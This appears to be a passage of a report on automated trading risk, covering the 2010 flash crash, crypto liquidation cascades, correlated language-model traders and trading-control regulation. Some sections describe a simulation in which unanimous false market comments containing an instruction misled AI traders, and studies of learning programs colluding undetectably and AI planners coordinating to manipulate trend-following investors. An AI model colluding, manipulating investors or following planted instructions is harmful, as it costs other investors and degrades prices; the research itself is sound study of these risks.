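Doubling k from 5 to 10 multiplies the algorithm's sales by more than five. If k is above about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), each contract sold leads to more than one further sale by the algorithm, and volume grows until the whole order is sold. Real trading would reach other limits first, because passing a contract on takes time and requires a willing buyer.

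The model does not take price into account, and neither did the fund group's algorithm. If the group had set a lowest acceptable price, the algorithm would have stopped selling once the price fell below it, however high the volume.

### What the records of fast traders show

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines what fast traders did, using records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. The data cover more than 15,000 accounts. An early version of the analysis contributed to the staff report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

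No one had a formal duty to make a market in the E-mini, so the authors had to identify market makers by their behaviour. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. An account qualified if it met three conditions on 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
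- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it ended.

The authors labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. On an average day before the crash, the High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of all volume and the 189 active Market Makers for about 10%. The classification used only data from the days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

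The High Frequency Traders and the Market Makers both bought as the price fell, but only up to about their usual limits. The first group together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the second never more than 1,500. While the price was falling, investors who were building up large short positions that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up long ones bought. That was roughly six times what the two groups were prepared to hold. Traders who moved in and out of larger positions bought most of the rest, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

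To test whether the two groups changed their behaviour during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues fitted an equation to each group's holdings, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ βᵢΔp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price, Δ means the change over one second, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. The coefficient δ was negative for both groups, so they tended to bring their holdings back towards zero. The β coefficients describe how a group trades as the price moves.

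High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose and sell as it fell, while Market Makers did the reverse. The Market Makers' behaviour changed as the price fell on 6 May, but only one of the High Frequency Traders' price coefficients differed significantly from normal, and a joint test found no significant change overall.

The High Frequency Traders tended to trade in the direction the price was moving, which is consistent with sniping, the practice of taking slower traders' out-of-date offers. On the days before the crash, they made 34% of all purchases that took waiting offers at the best price. Their share rose to 58% for the last 100 contracts before that price went up, then fell to 15% for the first 100 at the new price. The pattern was similar when prices fell, and on 6 May, the day of the crash.

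Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding was that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern, but those traders could still have done harm. Traders who normally sell as the price drops will add to a crash by continuing to do so. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell significantly further. The researchers do not claim that one caused the other, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their data also leave out orders that never traded, so the study can't show who withdrew bids.

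### How the crash spread to individual shares

Many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. According to CME Group, the E-mini reached its low of 1,056 points at 2:45:28, but shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture continued to fall. The New York Stock Exchange interrupted normal automatic trading in each of the three between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36. Orders then went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers, and the prices fell further. CME had an interest in showing that its own market recovered first, but the staff report describes the same sequence.

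The staff report attributes much of the damage in shares to missing buyers. Many automated systems had paused because prices had moved beyond preset limits, and their owners wanted time to check the data and their own risks. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no bids left. Some of the remaining bids were stub quotes, which some market makers posted at absurd prices such as one cent to meet a formal duty to quote. A stop-loss order that had turned into a market order would trade even at that price if there was no better bid. Lee and colleagues record that Accenture shares, which had traded at around $40, briefly sold for $0.01.

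Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Many of the orders came from private investors. The exchanges later cancelled the trades. By 3:08 the futures had recovered nearly all of their losses, and most shares were back at normal prices.

### The dispute over the cause

Critics of the staff report doubted that one seller could have had such an effect. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund group's algorithm did not push the price down by taking other traders' bids, because it never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the group's own trades in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the paper found that about half of the group's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders.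 Market orders take waiting bids, which undermines Nanex's argument.

The size of the sale can't fully explain the crash, because the algorithm sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall. Fewer traders were willing to buy during the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that buyers disappeared because arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy futures when they become cheap compared with shares and sell the shares at the same time, so a seller of futures also benefits from buyers in the stock market. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone.

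The researchers reported in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that prices for the same shares stopped matching across venues just before the crash. The first shares to show these gaps were also the first to crash. The timing supports their explanation, but arbitrageurs may also have stopped trading because prices were already becoming unreliable. The paper calls its evidence suggestive. It also found that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller, so the fund group was probably among those harmed by its own order.

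In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. According to the charges, his program placed large E-mini sell orders slightly above the market price on 6 May 2010 and kept moving them so that they would not trade. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made it look as though more people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

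Sarao's plea did not establish that he caused the crash. According to the authorities, he had switched the program off by 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash following. His orders may have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon. But by the time the price reached its low, the fund group had sold about $1.9 billion of contracts in real trades, about ten times the value of the orders Sarao meant to cancel.

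Flash crashes have also had other triggers. US share prices plunged briefly in April 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Kirilenko and colleagues point to sudden swings in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 as a sign that such events may be a lasting feature of automated markets.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

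Cryptocurrency exchanges are a built-in source of automatic selling because they close their customers' leveraged positions themselves. Much of this leveraged trading uses perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that traders put up collateral instead of the contract's full value, and that regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's.

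Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys $10,000 worth of such a contract. A 10% fall in price would wipe out the whole $1,000. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives a similar example. If the exchange requires at least $500 of collateral on this position, its program starts to sell after a fall of about 5%. This forced sale is called a liquidation, and no person has to approve it.

Liquidations can trigger more liquidations. In a simple illustration, every $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 1%, and every 1% fall triggers another $50 million of forced sales. The first $100 million leads to $50 million more, then $25 million, and so on. Total sales approach $200 million, and the price falls by about 2%. But if half the buyers leave, $100 million of sales might lower the price by 2%. Each round of forced sales then triggers another of the same size, so the price keeps falling.

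On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), citing the firm FTI Consulting, reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, the largest total on record, and that bitcoin fell to 18% below its all-time high. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) puts the start of the cascade at 20:50 UTC, which was 4:50 p.m. on a Friday in New York. The US stock market had closed for the weekend, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock.

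The $19 billion figure is approximate. Binance, one of the largest exchanges, no longer offers its records of individual liquidations for any date, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), so researchers using free public data have to infer from other figures when forced sales happened. The total also counts the full value of the positions closed, which can be many times what traders lost. In the example above, the liquidation would add about $9,500 to the total, although the trader put up only $1,000.

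*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* compares seven crypto cascades and describes the chain reaction as subcritical, meaning each liquidation set off fewer than one more on average. Such a chain eventually dies out, but it can still do great harm. If each $1 of forced sales causes another 80 cents of forced sales, total sales are five times the first round. The study's record of individual trades begins in May 2025, so it could measure the chain directly only in the October 2025 cascade.

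The same study reports that bitcoin's price showed critical slowing down before five of the seven cascades. This means that the price took longer to recover from small disturbances, as often happens when a system is close to a tipping point, and researchers had looked for it as an early warning. The two exceptions, in February and October 2025, both followed sudden news about tariffs. A monitor that watched only for this signal would have missed the October cascade, which was the largest.

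### Automatic deleveraging

In a fast fall, an exchange may be unable to close a customer's position before the collateral is gone. Suppose Ann puts up $10,000 as collateral and buys a contract on one bitcoin at $100,000. Ben takes the other side, so he gains when the price falls. At $90,000, Ann has lost all her collateral. If the price reaches $85,000 before the exchange can close her position, Ben is owed $15,000, but Ann's collateral covers only $10,000.

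The exchange first uses its insurance fund to cover the missing $5,000. If the fund can't cover it, the exchange closes Ben's position against Ann's at $90,000, which is called automatic deleveraging. Ben gets $10,000 and loses the other $5,000 of his profit. Exchanges usually choose whose positions to close by a formula that puts traders with large profits and high leverage first.

A conventional exchange or broker could pursue Ann for the debt. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* notes that this is often impossible on a crypto exchange where customers hold their own coins, so a program has to settle the loss at once by a fixed rule.

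Automatic deleveraging matches a losing position directly with a winning one, so the exchange does not have to sell Ann's contract into a market with few buyers. That takes some pressure off the price. But Ben may have made his bet only to protect bitcoin he owns elsewhere against a fall. Once the exchange closes his bet, he is exposed to further falls and may sell the bitcoin. A market maker in the same position may also stop bidding.

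The most precise figures come from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that publishes its rules and runs them on a public ledger. On 10 October 2025 it closed $2.047 billion of positions through automatic deleveraging, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Much of this happened between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, about half an hour after the cascade began. The study identifies three waves, of $177 million, $93 million and $387 million. The first hit mainly smaller coins, and the last mainly large ones such as ether and bitcoin. Binance also used automatic deleveraging that day, but no equally exact total is public.

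### The crypto falls of December 2026

Another large wave of liquidations came in early December 2026. Governments and technology companies had jointly warned organisations to upgrade their digital security quickly, after reports that AI laboratories had made major advances in cryptography. Cryptocurrencies depend on cryptography to protect ownership, and investors began to sell. Bitcoin fell by 13.66% on 3 December, its worst day since November 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Loses 13.66% in Sharpest Daily Slide Since FTX Collapse* (2026).

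The next day, at around 5:30 p.m. in New York, it dropped by about 10% in 30 minutes (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). The drop again came on a Friday after the stock market had closed. Exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion of positions in the 24 hours to 05:30 UTC on Saturday, the fifth-largest total on record (EconoTimes, 2026, *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record*). That is about a fifth of the total for October 2025. More than 500,000 traders lost positions during the sell-off.

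Liquidations probably made the fall on 4 December steeper, but prices did not recover quickly as they do in a flash crash. Bitcoin stood at $44,878 at 6:25 p.m., according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Hit $3.62 Billion as Market Cap Drops 15.6%* (2026), and was slightly lower more than six hours later. In May 2010 buyers came back within minutes because nothing had happened to make American companies worth much less. In December 2026 investors had a new reason to doubt what they owned, and they still had those doubts after the forced selling eased.

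## Trading programs that act alike or learn to collude

A firm's supervisors can see its own orders, positions and code but not other firms' programs, so they may miss two risks that arise only when many programs trade together. Programs built on similar models or data may all buy or sell at the same time. Programs that learn from experience may also come to compete less with one another, even if nobody programmed them to, which raises their profits at other investors' expense.

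The programs in the 2010 flash crash followed different rules and reacted to one another's trades. Similar programs can cause trouble even without reacting to one another, because a single piece of news may lead them all to buy or all to sell. Most of the evidence on both risks comes from simulated markets.

### Why shared mistakes do not cancel out

Suppose 100 programs each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors largely cancel if they are independent, because some programs buy too much and others too little. But if all the programs make the same error, their combined estimate is no more accurate than a single program's.

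Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put this into a formula. They divide each trader's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and so pushes the price towards that value. The other part, the residual, is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of the news. If N traders have residuals with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of their average residual is:

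(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. For a group of language models, the measured variance was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of about 0.010, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Number of models | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
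| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Given the measured correlation between the models' errors, going from eight models to 100 removes about a tenth of the remaining variance, whereas it would remove most of it if the errors were independent.

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios to find out what drives the correlation. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to every scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

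Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs using MMLU-Pro scores, and about 48% using Chatbot Arena ratings. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. If that result holds, a market whose firms buy their models from several companies may be less diverse than it looks.

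The sample is small, though. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift many results at once, and the usual significance tests will overstate how certain the pattern is. Most of the models listed in the appendix are small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, although the researchers call the models "frontier".

Part of the pattern may also arise because weaker models answer more erratically. Averaging five answers leaves in some of that randomness, which lowers the measured correlation even when two models have the same underlying tendency. This would change the explanation more than the practical result, since erratic trades, unlike consistent ones, do tend to cancel out in a market.

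Ross and colleagues suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. Models that learn from overlapping data may pick out the same features of a situation, or training on human preferences may push them towards the same kinds of answer.

### When the shared information is true, and when it is false

The researchers then put language models into a simulated market with one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The models received the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. They traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. After each round the price moved in proportion to the difference between total purchases and sales.

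The average gap between price and value fell steadily as the models replaced noise traders. Each simulated market contained only one kind of model. When the models made up the whole market, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously on mispricings, so the price took longer to adjust. Acting alike made prices more accurate here because the models were all responding to the same correct estimate.

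In the next experiment, each model also received eight market comments every round. In one version the comments were vague and conflicting, and the models still beat the noise traders. In the other, all eight comments said the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and advised trading on a lower figure.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and the estimate correctly puts its value at $120. A model that uses the estimate as given buys, but one that treats it as 25% too high values the share at $96 and sells, even though the share is underpriced. The false commentary led to many such trades. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the level with noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was vague, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did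 so when it was false.

This was a severe test because real commentators seldom agree unanimously for 100 rounds and the comments included an instruction. It resembled a deliberate attack on the models as much as a false rumour. But it shows that a group of traders can be accurate in one setting and badly wrong in another with the same models.

No simulated market contained more than one model, so the experiment can't establish that mixing models wouldn't help. The evidence for that claim comes from the 21 pairs.

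### Why AI agents herded less than people

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, appears to point the other way. It repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow others. Cipriani and Guarino had run the original experiment in 2009 with 32 financial professionals.

Herding can be sensible. Suppose each trader gets a private hint about whether a share is good or bad, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, so both evidently had hints that the share was good. A third trader has a hint that it is bad. That hint cancels out one of the good ones, and the remaining good hint makes the share 70% likely to be good. If the price has not yet risen to reflect this, the third trader should buy. The same reasoning applies to the fourth trader, and soon everyone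 may be buying because of the first two hints, even if those were wrong. Economists call this an information cascade.

Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, and averaged the results. They counted a decision as rational if it followed the trader's private information. The models decided rationally 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models disregarded their private information, they traded against the crowd.

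The models relied too much on their private hints and lost some profit by ignoring the information in earlier trades. The researchers then gave them extra guidance on how to maximise profit, to imitate the adjustments a financial firm would probably make before using such a model. With this guidance, the models joined cascades when it was profitable, though still not readily. Profit-seeking firms may therefore train out some of the independence that looked reassuring in the first experiment.

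An older kind of experiment, which tends to produce price bubbles when people trade, gave similar results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most language models kept prices close to the asset's fundamental value. GPT-3.5 inflated prices without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises. The models were generally less prone to bubbles than people, but their final portfolio values were also more alike, which the paper presents as a sign that their strategies varied less.

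Hansen and Lee measured whether traders copy one another, in an experiment that gave each trader a separate private hint, which guaranteed some variety. Ross and colleagues measured whether traders with the same information respond in the same way. This difference helps to reconcile the two bodies of evidence, because traders who never copy anyone can still all sell at once if they read the same report and reach the same conclusion. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk of many firms using similar models.

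One variation of the experiment does suggest how a shared quirk could matter. The original version labelled the hints with neutral colours. Using green for good hints and red for bad ones made little difference, but when the researchers swapped the two, the models made very few rational decisions, apparently because they had absorbed the usual human meaning of the colours. The same model may be making decisions at many firms, so a habit like this could affect more trading than one person's mistake would.

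### Mixed models do not guarantee mixed orders

An obvious remedy is for firms to use different models. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested whether using different models leads to different orders that reach the market. Their simulated markets contained five agents from each of three families of openly available models. They changed only how a company announcement was presented.

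When the announcement included text explaining a round of layoffs, agents running Mistral models traded at 74.7% of their opportunities, up from 14.0%. Their share of all orders in the announcement round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although the number of models installed had not changed. If the three model families had been equally active, each would have placed a third of the orders.

The effect also appeared in a preregistered study of six further events. The researchers added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to identical facts. On average this shifted 21% of active trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% in a repeat test with different wording. They did not establish why the models reacted this way or measure the effect on prices. Still, a regulator who counted the different models firms had installed could overestimate how varied their orders would be on the day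 of an important announcement.

### Why informed traders would like to hold back

Collusion is a different problem, because the programs profit from it. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $50 is worth $53. All purchases in a round are made at the same price, which rises by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares the two buy in total. Each trader wants to buy while the price is below $53, but each purchase raises the price for both.

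| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 10,000 | 10,000 | $52.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both hold back | 7,500 | 7,500 | $51.50 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| A breaks ranks | 11,250 | 7,500 | $51.88 | $12,656 | $8,438 |

Both programs earn more if both hold back. But each can earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back, so competition normally returns. When both hold back, their extra profit comes from the sellers, who receive $51.50 instead of $52. The price is also further from the true value of $53, which makes it a less accurate guide for everyone else.

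Human traders could agree to hold back, but they would have to communicate, and that would leave evidence. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji examined whether learning programs could reach the same outcome without an agreement. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the programs coordinated their trading and earned more than they would have under competition.

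### How the programs learn to do it

The simulated market of Dou, Goldstein and Ji runs for many rounds. In each round the asset has a new value, which a few informed traders know. Noise traders also take part, and another group of investors responds to the price without knowing the value. A market maker sees the combined orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price.

The informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs that use a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation it can recognise. After a round, it updates the score of the order it has just placed:

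new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and γ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually chooses the order with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often over time. Its designers give it no theory of the market and no information that it has rivals.

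The programs reached collusive profits in two ways. One is punishment after a price trigger. In the example above, B can see the price but not A's orders. If the price rises well above $51.50, A has probably bought too much, and B responds by competing fully for a while. Buying too much earns A an extra $1,406 once, while each round of competition costs it $1,250 compared with holding back, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make it unprofitable. The programs learn from experience, without being given this strategy, that large orders lead to poor profits in later rounds.

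Punishment works only if B can tell from the price what A did, which it can't do if noise traders often push the price up by themselves. In the simulations, collusion through punishment appeared only where there was little noise trading and prices did not reflect the true value too closely.

The other route works even in noisy markets and comes from an error in how the programs learn. Suppose a large order earns $100 on average and a small one $90, but the profit on the large order varies more. After one unlucky round, the program's estimate for large orders might drop to $60. It then switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If a lucky round had raised the estimate to $140, the program would have kept placing large orders, and their results would soon have corrected it. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and the program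 becomes too cautious.

A single overcautious program would lose business to its rivals. But if all the programs learn in the same way, they all become overcautious and earn higher profits by holding back. The second route is therefore another case of programs acting alike. It also fits poorly with Hansen and Lee's description of collusion as strategic and deliberate coordination, because no program is responding to what another has done.

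On both routes, the programs trade less on their information, so prices reflect less of it. The market can also become less liquid. An inspector who examined one firm's program would find no message to a competitor and no instruction to collude. On the second route, the inspector would not find a punishment strategy either, only a program that seemed cautious.

### Planning ahead and trend-following investors

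Later work by Dou and Goldstein shows how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), an article from their business school. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as many trend-following programs are designed to do.

The general trick is old. Suppose a share is worth $50 and informed traders know it. They buy until the price reaches $51, trend followers take the rise as a signal to buy and push the price to $53, and the informed traders sell to them. When the price returns to $50, the trend followers lose money.

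A trader who considers only the current round would not start this, since it means paying $51 for something worth $50. A program that plans ahead works out how today's purchase will affect tomorrow's prices, and can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The informed traders have to coordinate because the scheme fails if one of them sells early. In the earlier simulations, programs that held back left the price too close to where it started. Manipulating trend followers instead moves the price past the true value and then back, which adds to volatility.

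### What a simulation can show about live markets

In a simulation, researchers can set an asset's true value, change one condition at a time and repeat the same day as often as they like, which nobody can do in a live market. The results are good evidence that a mechanism can work and of the conditions it needs, but not of how often it occurs.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market has a single asset, a true value that trading does not affect and a simplified form of liquidity. Real firms adapt and face limits on what they may hold. A risk manager would probably notice a program that kept selling while its losses grew. These differences could make the effects weaker or stronger than in the simulation.

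The collusion results depend heavily on repetition, because Q-learning needs a very large number of rounds under stable conditions. A live market may change before the programs have learned to hold back from competing. However, firms usually train such programs in simulators first, so the learning could take place before live trading, and several firms could train theirs on similar data. A program trained against simulated rivals may still behave differently when it faces other ones.

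Live data make it hard to tell why funds trade alike. If ten funds sell on the same morning, they may be copying one another, using the same model or reacting sensibly to the same bad news. Hansen and Lee cite this difficulty as one reason for working in a laboratory. The evidence from practice is mixed. AI-driven hedge funds have shown low correlation with one another, while language-model agents trading live have crowded into a single crypto token.

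A regulator could learn more from records that identify the accounts behind each trade, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the flash crash. But it would also need to know which model each account was running, which trading records don't include. Ross and colleagues propose audits that measure the correlation between widely used models directly, by giving them the same scenarios. Such an audit would be cheap because it would need no trading data, but it would miss anything a firm had added to its model.

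### The Bank of England's concerns

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned about the risks of similar trading programs before most of these experiments were run. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he imagined a program that values assets better than people can. Investors would move their money to it, and human traders would leave the market. Firms would then converge on whichever design worked best. As more money pursued the same trades, returns would shrink, and firms would use more leverage to keep up their profits. Even a modest shock could then force many firms to sell.

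Hall argued that markets are diverse partly because people are limited, and each trader misses something different. He was also concerned about programs that trade on predictions of other people's orders. If such a program predicts heavy selling, it will sell first, even when the asset is already cheap. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, a trade-press report of the speech, adds the concern that agents could collude in ways that evade detection.

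He presented the speech as a thought experiment about future systems. He called the move towards greater correlation his intuition, but said AI traders might turn out to be as varied as people. The finding that more capable models behave more alike gives his intuition some support, though it comes from a small set of models.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, though he listed herding as a possible risk (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a related concern about traders who rely on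 a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact, and that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that the committee is also concerned about agents that work exactly as intended. If many of them respond to similar information, they could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can react.

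The committee still believes that firms make limited use of such agents in the most important financial functions. Business Quarter cites a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Among firms that answered it in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures are weak evidence about trading in particular.

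The Bank is also running its own tests, which it told Parliament in April would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). In one project, it is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated.

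BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 without giving results, and Business Quarter still described it as under way in late November. Comparing the two kinds of manager under the same conditions should show whether language models add to the correlation that rule-based funds already produce, which Ross and colleagues did not measure. The project's stated aims do not mention collusion.

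## Order limits, kill switches and monitoring inside the firm

A firm can check a trading program before release, at each change, as it sends each order, during trading and afterwards. These checks measure different things, so one may catch a fault that another misses. Knight Capital and Citigroup both had limits, but enough mistaken orders got past those limits to cause large losses.

### Whom the rules bind

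The SEC adopted the main US rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market-access rule), in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. It also covers orders that customers send through them. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones.

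A hedge fund that trades through a broker has no duty under this rule, but its orders must pass the broker's controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the self-regulator of US brokers, explains that the rule is meant to protect the broker's finances, other firms and the market. A customer can therefore lose a great deal without breaching any limit. The rule covers securities, including shares, share options, bonds and some digital assets, but not index futures such as the E-mini, which the CFTC regulates.

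In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, places the duties on the investment firm that runs the program. It is much more detailed than the US rule. A firm that buys its program from a supplier remains fully responsible for it, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm that lets clients trade through its connection must apply its own controls to their orders, whatever controls the clients have.

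The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the FCA publishes the UK version. Its articles on testing, order limits, the kill function and live monitoring date from 1 January 2021. The latest change to their chapter, on 23 October 2025, concerned the yearly self-assessment, which the firm's risk managers must write, its internal auditors (if it has any) must audit and senior management must approve. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* notes that the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS5/18 sets further expectations.

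ESMA's briefing of February 2026 is guidance and does not change the law. It follows a check by national supervisors in 2024, prompted by the flash crash in Nordic shares at the time of Citigroup's mistaken sale. The supervisors found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so RTS 6 remains the main source of duties for such systems.

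The best recent evidence of how firms apply these rules is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The regulator read the latest self-assessments of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, requested data from them and met some of them. It found that the assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, but that compliance still varied considerably. It required senior staff at two of the ten firms to make formal commitments, called attestations, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review describes no live tests of the controls, so its favourable findings are more about the controls' design than how they would perform in an emergency.

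### Testing before release

Testing shows how a program behaves in conditions that its developers choose. RTS 6 requires firms to test a program before releasing or substantially updating it. They must use an environment separate from their live systems and also confirm that the program works with the exchange's own system. Before release, they must set limits on the number of instruments the program trades and venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions.

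Once a year, the firm must also test whether its systems can cope with heavy traffic. The test uses twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm recorded in the previous six months. Because it tests capacity, a program with a faulty trading rule could still pass.

Many tests replay old market prices, which do not respond to the program's orders. A program that buys a million shares in such a test may appear to get a good price, but in a real market its order would push the price up. Tests also tend to cover the functions developers intend to use. A test of Knight's new function might not have run the abandoned code that later caused the loss.

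In the FCA's review, some firms tested programs against imagined market shocks, others against past ones, and some against both. At some firms the tests were unsophisticated or covered too few conditions. Firms that bought programs from suppliers relied on the suppliers' tests, and some did not understand well how those programs had been developed. Firms were more cautious about releasing programs. They introduced them slowly, and the better firms began with small trades that staff examined closely. Many also fully reviewed a program before using it in a new market, even if it had run for years elsewhere.

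### Changes to a live program

RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change before it reaches the live system. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. ESMA counts a change as material if it may alter how the program behaves, how much risk it takes or whether it complies with the rules. Its examples include replacing a data feed, raising a risk threshold and retraining a machine-learning component.

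A firm can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. If it reviews only changes that raise a program's usual position by 10% or more, ten successive increases of 5% each would escape review, yet together they would make the position 63% larger. ESMA warns about this accumulation, especially in AI systems that firms regularly recalibrate. The FCA found that most firms had a clear definition of a material change, but some had not written it down. A few checked past changes for any that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

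These procedures work only if people can't bypass them when changing a live program. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, an employee was able to bypass them for nearly two years.

### Two Sigma's unauthorised model changes

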